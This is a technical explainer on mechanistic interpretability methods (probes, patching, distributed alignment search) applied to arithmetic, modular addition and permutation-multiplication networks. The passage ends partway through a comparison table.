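# Using interpretability to inspect how language models reason on formal and compositional tasks

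## What it means to inspect a model's reasoning on a formal task

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts the constants until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover that method. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

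Much of this research uses formal tasks, in which a fixed rule determines the right answer. Examples include adding numbers, evaluating a logical formula, and deducing a conclusion from premises. Many of these tasks are also compositional, meaning that a solver needs partial results to reach the final one. This section uses the expression (2+3)×4 as a small example throughout.

Researchers choose formal tasks mainly because they need to know what to look for inside the model. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) points out that a researcher cannot ask whether a network implements an algorithm without first having one in mind, and that the relevant relations in ordinary language or vision are rarely precise enough to supply one. In arithmetic, the researcher knows the rule and can write down the candidate algorithms. A short program can also generate any number of test questions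 with their correct answers, including pairs that differ in a single digit.

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on nested sums such as "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", which the networks read one word at a time. A recursive solver works out each bracket separately and stores the outer results until they are needed. A cumulative solver keeps one running total and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. Both give the same final answer, but after the word "three" the recursive solver holds −1 (two minus three) while the cumulative solver holds 6 (five minus two plus three). The internal state of their best network matched the cumulative values much better, with a correlation of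 0.95 against 0.52 on expressions of nine numbers. The match was poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right, so the cumulative hypothesis was only roughly correct.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. It turns each token into a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands long in a large one. This list is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it.

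Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention adds information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to the stream of the current one. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes that sum through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token. Any number or list of numbers that the model computes along the way is called an activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

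This architecture limits where the model can compute each value. Attention only carries information forward from earlier tokens, so in the prompt "(2+3)×4=", the stream at the token "2" cannot contain anything about the 3. The sum 5 can first appear at the "3". The answer 20 has to be in the stream at "=" by the last layer, because the model reads it out there.

### Solving, representing and using

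Suppose the model is given (2+3)×4 and answers 20. It may have added first, getting 5 as an intermediate quantity, and then multiplied by 4. It may have multiplied out, getting 8 and 12 as intermediate quantities, and then added those. Or it may have memorised the answer, as in a lookup table, which has no intermediate quantities. Memorising is feasible because there are only 729 expressions of the form (a+b)×c with digits from 1 to 9.

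Darade and Thorat separate three questions that researchers often treat as one: whether a model solves the task, whether the intermediate quantities of a candidate algorithm are present inside it, and whether it uses those quantities to produce its answer. Accuracy on expressions that were absent from training answers the first question and rules out a pure lookup table. It doesn't show whether the model adds first or multiplies out, because both methods give the same answer on every input.

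### Reading a quantity from the activations

To test whether a quantity is present in a model's activations, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that reads the quantity from them. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation at one layer and position, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For the example, the researcher runs the model on several hundred expressions, fits w and b so that the output is close to the sum in the brackets, and then checks the fit on new expressions. A successful probe returns 5 for (2+3)×4. A related method, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's final conversion into logits to an earlier layer and shows which token would score highest if that layer were the last.

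*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens and linear probes to Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on expressions of this kind. The model answered 4,401 of 8,547 correctly. For 2,799 of the correct answers, about 64%, the logit lens showed the intermediate result as the top token at some layer between 16 and 27. Linear probes, however, could read it well from the first layer onwards.

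The gap between layer 1 and layer 16 probably arises because a linear probe can do the addition itself, at least when the intermediate result is a sum. A sum is a linear function of its parts, so if an activation only holds copies of the 2 and the 3, the probe can get the 5 by weighting both equally. The logit lens has no fitted weights that could do this, so its result is better evidence that the model has computed the 5.

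Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed*, measured how much probes can mislead, both when they fail and when they succeed. He made ten copies of each word problem, differing in one digit, and examined the activations at the last token of the prompt in four language models. A probe that could compare the ten copies identified the digit with an average accuracy of at least 79% in every model, so the digit was clearly present. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, was only 12% to 27% accurate on the same activations, where guessing gives 10%. More training data narrowed the gap but did not close it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a quantity is absent. A successful probe is also ambiguous. An irrelevant number and even a colour word left traces at the same position, so a probe for a "computed" value may be detecting the inputs.

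Two of Merin's remedies apply to the example. One is to train the same probe on a bare list of the input digits and count only what the activations add beyond that. The other is to change the operation, for example from 6+1 to 6−1. If an activation holds some generic mixture of 6 and 1, 7 and 5 will be about equally easy to read from it in both prompts. If the model has computed the bracket, 7 should be easier to read than 5 in the first prompt, and 5 easier than 7 in the second.

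A network may compute a quantity without using it to produce the answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a tiny network that takes three numbers x, y and z, and has three hidden units that compute x+y, x+y+z and z. The output copies the second unit and doesn't depend on the other two. For the input (4, 5, 6), the hidden units hold 9, 15 and 6, and a probe on the first unit reads the sum 9 perfectly. Changing that 9 to 1,000 leaves the output at 15. Darade and Thorat found the same behavior in a trained model that extracts digits in other number bases.

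### Changing the activations

To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to intervene. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component or connection, often by setting its output to zero, and seeing what the model can no longer do. When Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues zeroed the attention output of the first layer, the model failed on 95.7% of the expressions it had previously got right. When they did the same at the second layer, it failed on 42.2%. These results show that the model needs those components, but reveal little about what it uses them for. Tokens can first receive information from one another in the first layer's attention, so nearly all later computation depends on it. Darade and Thorat add that an ablation can push a model into a state it would never reach in normal operation, and errors in such a state are hard to interpret. If an ablation doesn't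 change the answer, the component may be irrelevant, or another one may supply the same information.

Patching avoids part of this problem by substituting a realistic value. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, the donor, saves an activation, and writes it into the same place during a run on the original prompt. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) specifies a procedure for plain additions. It uses only pairs of prompts with different sums, both of which the unmodified model answers correctly. At a chosen layer, it overwrites the residual stream either at the last token or at all the other tokens, lets the remaining layers run, and counts a success only if the output equals the donor's sum. Patching the earlier tokens should produce the donor's sum until the layer where the relevant information has moved to the last token, after which patching the last token should produce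 it.

To test whether a model uses the intermediate sum when it computes (2+3)×4, researchers can replace the activation thought to hold that sum with the corresponding activation from a donor problem, such as (1+6)×9. If the activation holds the sum and the model uses it, 5 becomes 7 and the output changes from 20 to 28. If the activation instead holds the finished answer, the output becomes 63. The donor needs a different multiplier because with (1+6)×4, the output would be 28 in both cases.

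| Output after patching from (1+6)×9 into (2+3)×4 | What it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 28, which is (1+6)×4 | The activation carries the sum, and later layers multiply it by 4 | Whether it holds 7, or 1 and 6 separately |
| 63, the donor's answer | The activation carries the answer, or everything needed to reach it | Whether the model computed the sum on the way |
| 45, which is (2+3)×9 | The activation carries the multiplier | Where the sum is, if anywhere |
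| 21, which is 1×9 + 3×4 | The model multiplies out, and the activation carries the first product | Where the second product is |
| 20, no change | The answer does not depend on what differs at this place | Whether the sum matters at another layer or position |

One such result could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the same logic with a network that adds three numbers. Patching the sum of the first two numbers from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should give 4+5+3 = 12, whereas the unpatched runs give 15 and 6.

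### Distributed alignment search

Patching a whole position replaces everything stored there, including both the multiplier and the sum. Replacing only the sum would be a cleaner test, but this is difficult because the sum may not be stored in any single coordinate of the residual stream.

Suppose a model's residual stream has just two numbers, and it stores the sum along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the multiplier along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). For (2+3)×4, the stream is 5 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or (6.2, 1.6). For (1+6)×9, it is (11.4, 0.2). Neither number is the sum or the multiplier. Copying only the first number from the second stream into the first gives (11.4, 1.6), which represents a sum of 8.12 and a multiplier of 8.16, values that no whole-number expression would produce. A researcher who patched one number at a time would wrongly conclude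 that this model does not represent the sum.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to deal with this. It searches for the directions that carry a given quantity and patches only along those. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the patch as

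h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the original activation, a list of d numbers, and h_c is the activation at the same place for the donor (or counterfactual) prompt. R is a table of d rows and k columns, where the researcher chooses k. Each column is a direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others. Rᵀ is R with rows and columns exchanged, and multiplying an activation by Rᵀ gives its coordinates along the k directions. The bracket is therefore the difference between donor and original in those coordinates. Multiplying by R turns this difference back into a list of d numbers, and h is the activation with which the model continues. The part of the original activation perpendicular to all the columns of R stays the same.

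In the two-number stream, k is 1 and R is the single column (0.6, 0.8). Rᵀh_o is 5 and Rᵀh_c is 7, so the patch adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to h_o and gives (7.4, 3.2). That point represents a sum of 7 and a multiplier of 4, so a model that then multiplies them will answer 28.

In a real model nobody knows R in advance, so DAS learns it. The researcher freezes the model's weights, patches the model on many pairs of prompts, and adjusts R by gradient descent so that the patched model gives the answer the candidate algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patches on new pairs for which the model's output matches that prediction.

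A high IIA needs careful interpretation, because the training optimizes for the result the researcher hopes to see. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, by exploiting random structure. The baseline also varies with the task. Their networks answered true or false, so guessing scores 50%, whereas a wrong patch in arithmetic will rarely produce the predicted number.

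The same researchers ran into the ambiguity in the first row of the table. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, and DAS found directions that seemed to carry the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%. A second search inside those directions split them almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so the model had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. An equivalent check for (2+3)×4 would look for a part of the "sum" directions that holds only the first number. If copying that part from a run on (1+6)×9 into the run on (2+3)×4 changes the answer from 20 to 16, which is (1+3)×4, then the activation holds the operands and the addition happens later.

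A high IIA is also very weak evidence for an algorithm that is easy to satisfy. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, and tested several hypotheses at every layer. The hypothesis that the model holds the complete total X+Y+Z scored perfectly at all layers, including early ones where the three numbers were demonstrably still separate. It could hardly fail, because directions that carry all three numbers also determine their total. The partial hypotheses were the informative ones. Up to layer 4, each number could be swapped by itself. Between layers 4 and 11, the hypotheses that one pair had already been summed were each right for only some of the patches, X+Y more often than the other two pairs. They concluded that the model is in different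 states for different inputs, so no single order of addition describes it.

### Two ways to search for an explanation

A full explanation has two components, an algorithm and a claim about where in the network each step of the algorithm happens. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) sort existing methods by which component each identifies first.

The "where-then-what" strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. A circuit is a part of the network that connects input to output and reproduces the behaviour without the rest. One common procedure for finding it starts at the output and works backwards. It removes each incoming connection in turn, keeps those whose removal lowers accuracy by more than a threshold, and repeats the process for the parts that feed them. The researcher then tests the circuit by measuring its circuit error,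 the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole model. For (2+3)×4, the search might return a few attention connections that bring the 2, the 3 and the 4 to the "=" position, plus the MLPs there. That would be a real finding about the model, but it wouldn't show whether the model adds first or multiplies out, because either calculation could take place inside those MLPs.

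The reverse strategy, "what-then-where", starts from a written algorithm and searches the model's activations for parts that behave as the algorithm's intermediate quantities should. DAS is the standard tool. The meaning of each step is clear from the start, but the search can only find algorithms that someone has proposed. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose the candidates. There are also infinitely many of them because, as Pîslar and colleagues observe, one can always add useless steps to an algorithm that works.

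Neither strategy guarantees that only one explanation will fit. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations that passed the same tests in networks small enough to check every possibility. A good score for the add-first account of (2+3)×4 is therefore much stronger evidence if someone has searched just as hard for the 8 and the 12 that multiplying first would produce, and failed to find them.

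## Modular addition: different algorithms behind the same answers

Modular addition, written (a+b) mod p, gives the remainder after dividing a+b by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so (10+3) mod 12 = 1. Small networks learn the task perfectly, and researchers can run them on every possible input. Even so, researchers who studied nearly identical networks have described two different algorithms, and others have since argued that both are the same algorithm.

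After training, the list of numbers with which such a network first represents an input, called its embedding, often contains the coordinates of a point on a circle:

E_a = (cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a)), with w_k = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency. Adding 1 to a moves the point k/p of the way round the circle. On the dial, where p is 12, each hour is a step of 30° when k = 1 and 150° when k = 5. Both step sizes reach the same twelve points, but in a different order. A network usually has several such circles, each with its own k.

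### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Here that took around 10,000 passes through the training data. To see what had changed, they worked out what the finished network computes. Their account, which later acquired the name Clock, has three steps:

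1. Place a and b on a circle, at the angles w_k a and w_k b.
2. Add the two angles, which gives the point (cos(w_k(a+b)), sin(w_k(a+b))).
3. Give each candidate answer c the logit cos(w_k(a+b−c)), and add up these logits over all the circles.

For 10+3 on the dial, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The logit is 1 for the answer 1, about 0.87 for its neighbours 12 and 2, and −1 for 7, which is directly opposite 1 on the dial.

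On a single circle, the right answer's neighbours score almost as well as it does, and a larger modulus narrows the gap. Modulo 113, a circle with k = 1 would give the right answer a logit of 1 and the next number 0.998. Using several frequencies solves the problem, because numbers that are close on one circle are far apart on another. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

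A network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it can only add angles by way of a trigonometric identity:

cos(θ+φ) = cos θ · cos φ − sin θ · sin φ

Here θ is the angle of a on the circle and φ is the angle of b. The identity requires multiplying a term that depends on a by one that depends on b. Adding embeddings can't produce these products, so some non-linear part of the network must compute them.

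Several findings supported the Clock. The embeddings, neurons and logits all varied periodically with the inputs. The weights that turn neuron activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along the ten matching directions, cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neuron activations. The formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

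This evidence is strong for the beginning and end of the algorithm but weaker for the middle, because Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together without showing how the computation is divided between them.

### The Pizza

Attention can multiply because it scales the information it moves by a weight that depends on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without this ability by training two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention, which gives every token the same fixed weight and so can only add the two embeddings. Both models learned circular embeddings and answered perfectly, but Model A did not behave like a model using the Clock algorithm.

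The algorithm they proposed for Model A works inside the circle. It starts from the midpoint between the two embeddings:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2))

The second bracket gives a direction, at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, and a negative value flips the midpoint to the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one straight line through the centre. These lines cut the disc into slices, which gave the algorithm its name.

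| Inputs on the dial | Right answer | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Doubling 15° gives 30°, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. The first three pairs therefore all lead to 1 o'clock.

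Absolute values are enough to approximately double the midpoint's angle. If the midpoint lies at angle t and distance r, its coordinates are r·cos t and r·sin t. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t for any t, |r·cos t| − |r·sin t| is approximately r·cos 2t. For 10 and 3, this gives 0.18, while the exact value is 0.22. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives approximately r·sin 2t. The neurons in these models apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so two neurons can together compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated combinations in the trained network.

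The last step is the same as in the Clock. For one circle, the two algorithms give these logits:

Clock: cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance r. The further apart two points on a circle are, the shorter the vector that results from averaging them, and taking absolute values preserves that length. The Clock multiplies instead, and the identity above turns two points on the circle into a third point on the circle, so the distance is always 1. A network that adds the embeddings first cannot avoid the extra factor. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric weighted sum of the sines and cosines of two angles x and y equals cos((x−y)/2) times something that depends only on x+y.

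The Pizza fails on opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre of the dial. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) share that midpoint even though their answers are 8 and 10, so no later step can tell them apart. The Clock handles 1 and 7 correctly because it adds their angles, and 30° plus 210° is 240°, which is 8 o'clock. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but it has near-opposites, for which the Pizza's logits are close to zero for every candidate answer.

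### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues based several tests on these differences. One of them, gradient symmetry, measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b, using the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses should be identical. In the Clock, each input's effect depends on the other input, so the responses generally differ.

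Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a−b. It is the average standard deviation of that logit among input pairs with the same a−b, divided by its standard deviation among all pairs. A value near 0 means that a−b almost determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm.

They also isolated circles, by stripping the embeddings down to two dimensions that contain one circle, or to six dimensions that contain three.

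| Test, modulo 59 | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with one circle | 32.8% | not reported |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Variance in single-circle logits explained by the Clock formula | about 75% | not reported |
| Variance in single-circle logits explained by the Pizza formula | about 99% | not reported |

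The gradient result for Model A is the least informative of these, since constant attention nearly forces a network to treat its two inputs alike. The logit formulas are a better test, because the Clock could have explained 99% of the variance but did not. The pattern of errors is also persuasive, because with a single circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a−b, as the Pizza predicts, while Model B's did not depend on a−b.

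Besides using several circles, Model A had another way to handle near-opposite pairs. Each of its three main circles was paired with a second circle that placed every number at twice the angle. On the dial, doubling puts both 1 and 7 at 60°, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. The opposite direction is 240°, or 8 o'clock, which is the correct answer to 1 + 7. The same rule gives 10 for 2 + 8. Zhong and colleagues thought that these "accompanying pizzas" mattered little by the end of training, because on their own they gave only 16.7% accuracy.

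Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, showed that the doubled frequencies matter more than that. In a constant-attention network with all of its circles in place, the Clock formula fitted the logits better than the Pizza formula, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. When they kept only the part of the output that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85. The doubled frequencies account for the difference by adding a term proportional to −cos(w_k(a−b)) · cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which favours the right answer where the Pizza is weak. If that term has half the weight of the main one, the logit of the right answer varies only between 0.5 and 0.75 as the inputs move apart, instead of between 0 and 1.

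A network can therefore use the Pizza method and still produce logits that look like the Clock's, so a good fit to the Clock formula, including the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported, provides little evidence of how the network computed them. Isolating one circle removes the correction, which is probably why the Pizza formula did so well in the earlier test.

Yip and colleagues also explained how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one midpoint direction, and its effect on the logits is centred on twice that angle. These directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral whose exact value is proportional to cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The approximation error was 3% to 5% in their main network. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starting points, every neuron had the expected match between input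 and output frequency, and in another 27, all but a few neurons did.

### What decides which one a network learns

Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers between the two extremes by replacing each attention pattern M with αM + (1−α)J, where J is the constant pattern and the attention rate α runs from 0 (Model A) to 1 (Model B). One-layer networks with a low attention rate scored as Pizzas and those with a high rate scored as Clocks, and the change between them was fairly sharp. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention rate. They argue that this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

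Some networks fell between Clock and Pizza, perhaps because some of their circles worked one way and some the other. Most networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of those with one layer, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

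### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of a single algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then the remainders on division by each factor determine any number below the modulus. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. The numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 on division by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. Those that leave a remainder of 10 on division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

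In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 repeats its response every six numbers, so it responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. Mathematicians call such a set a coset. The modulus 67 is prime and has no cosets of this kind. A neuron with frequency 11 then repeats its response roughly every 6.1 numbers and responds to numbers that are only nearly equivalent, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. In their account, each neuron raises the logits of one approximate coset that contains the answer, and neurons with different frequencies narrow the candidates down to one.

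They tested this on transformers with constant and with ordinary attention, and on networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer of every type, the input to most neurons was close to the sum of one cosine of a and one cosine of b at the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted formulas usually left accuracy intact. They also proved that random frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the others when their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically with the modulus.

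Those first-layer sums contain no products, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described neurons with formulas that do. The two descriptions can both be right, because McCracken and colleagues fitted the neurons' inputs while Nanda and colleagues fitted their outputs, and applying ReLU to a sum of two cosines creates products of them. However, the newer result challenges the idea that attention does the multiplication before the MLP receives its input.

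Much the same team argued that point further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock and examined the inputs to its neurons at one frequency. Across input pairs (a, b), these formed a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make, rather than the circle they would have formed if attention had added the angles. The disc was nearly identical to the one in a published Pizza. They then trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these were mostly pairs in which a and b were close together. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

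That conclusion is somewhat too strong for their data. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention did respond directly to the sum a+b, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention there as a weak non-linearity. They also recomputed the two measures from 2023. The ranges for the two architectures overlapped, so neither measure always distinguishes them, but the distributions differed significantly. The statistical distance between the distributions was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.77 for gradient symmetry, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the two are very close under all metrics.

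Later work shows how the Pizza's dependence on a−b can disappear between the neurons and the output. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that add their two inputs before a layer of neurons. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value or the square after training left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with x or x³ reduced it to about 4%. For the squaring version, the paper shows that each neuron's contribution contains the factor cos²(w_k(a−b)/2), the square of the Pizza's factor. It then proves that if every frequency is present and the neurons are evenly spread, the contributions add up to a logit for the right answer that is the same for all pairs of different numbers. The factor still produces two smaller false peaks, at 2a and 2b.

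This makes distance irrelevance a poor guide to what happens inside a network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for all its networks, which were trained modulo 31 with several learning rules. None of them is a Pizza by the 2023 threshold of 0.6, but the measure is computed only from logits.

The disagreement is partly about facts. Researchers can measure whether attention delivers a finished sum of angles to the MLP, and the measurements mostly contradict the Clock account of that step, even in a network that gave rise to the label. They can also measure whether the logits depend on a−b, and Models A and B still differ on that point.

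The rest depends on what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of one search program that store their data differently. They also draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physically carries out the steps. They say their account describes the first of these, so two different methods could still fit it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They argue that this definition works only if someone first fixes a level of detail. They tested their similarity measure on networks built to check whether a list is a permutation. Four different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average when compared with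 one another and 0.01 when compared with counting methods, so similarity was a matter of degree.

The more abstract account of modular addition covers more networks but predicts less about each one. It correctly predicts that a network nobody has examined yet will have periodic neurons and use a small number of frequencies. A researcher still needs the Pizza algorithm to predict that Model A, reduced to one circle, will fail on numbers that lie opposite each other.

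## Multiplying permutations: rival explanations tested by proof

A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them. Doing one permutation and then another gives a third, called their product. There are 120 permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs, and small networks can learn to compute the product of every pair. As with modular addition, researchers who studied nearly identical networks proposed two different explanations. A third team then tried to turn each explanation into a mathematical proof of the networks' accuracy, and the attempt showed how much each one left unexplained.

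Unlike addition, multiplying permutations depends on order. The product xy means "first y, then x". Suppose y swaps the contents of places 1 and 2, and x swaps the contents of places 2 and 3. Then xy moves the object in place 1 to place 2 and then to place 3, while yx leaves it in place 1 at the first step and then moves it to place 2.

The network has a single hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons. Neuron i has one number l_i(x) for each possible first input, one number r_i(y) for each possible second input and one output weight u_i(z) for each candidate answer z. The logit of z is

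Σ_i u_i(z) · ReLU[l_i(x) + r_i(y)] + bias(z)

An explanation has to account for these numbers and show why the total is highest when z = xy.

### Groups and representations

The 120 permutations, together with this product, form a group called S5. In a group, any two members combine to give a member of the group, one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock face also form a group, with addition as the operation.

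A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. On the clock face, the matrix for each hour can be a rotation by that hour's angle, so multiplying matrices adds the angles, as in the Clock algorithm. For permutations, the obvious choice is a 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones that shuffles a list of five numbers. Shuffling never changes the sum of the list, so one of the five dimensions carries no information, and removing it leaves the four-dimensional "standard" representation. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Both are among the seven irreducible representations of S5, meaning those that cannot be broken down further.

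### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks compute with such matrices. Writing ρ(x) for the matrix of x, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(xy).
3. Score each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹).

For the 5×5 permutation matrices, the trace counts the objects that xy and z send to the same place. It is 5 when z is the right answer and at most 3 otherwise. For rotations of the clock face, the trace is twice the Clock algorithm's logit, so that algorithm is a special case.

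In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the traces for the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only that part of the logits cut the test loss by 70%. The input embedding table could have had 120 independent dimensions but had only 17, with 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix and one for the sign. The team could also read the entries of ρ(xy) from the hidden neurons, but they did not show how neurons that add two numbers and apply ReLU multiply two matrices.

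In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same architecture and found that l_i and r_i took only a few distinct values, each belonging to one coset. A typical coset here is the set of 24 permutations that put object 1 in place 5. They found no matrix multiplication, except for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers.

A neuron can test for membership of that coset if the five places are numbered −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Its r_i(y) is the number of the place where y puts object 1, and its l_i(x) is minus the number of the place whose contents x moves to place 5. If the two places are the same, the product puts object 1 in place 5 and the numbers cancel. If they differ, the sum is nonzero. ReLU removes negative sums, so a second neuron with reversed signs detects those cases. When either neuron fires, the product is outside the coset, and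 the output weights lower the logits of the 24 candidates inside it relative to the rest. Tests for all 25 combinations of object and place together rule out every wrong answer.

Across 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, more than 99.2% of neurons followed the cosets of some subgroup at least partly, and most followed them almost perfectly. Removing the others left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. The output weights also supported the coset explanation. Their average correlation was 81.4% between neurons for the same coset, but −0.2% between neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, even though such neurons often share a representation.

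### Why the evidence did not decide

Much of the evidence that the network multiplies matrices is equally consistent with it using cosets. The trace equals the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, which is also the number of these cosets that contain both xy and z. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this link. A network that rules out cosets will therefore produce logits that correlate with traces even if it never multiplies a matrix.

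The evidence for cosets had a similar weakness. Stander and colleagues altered their networks in several ways and found that accuracy changed as they expected. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups with useful cosets, so the coset explanation cannot be true of these networks.

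| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
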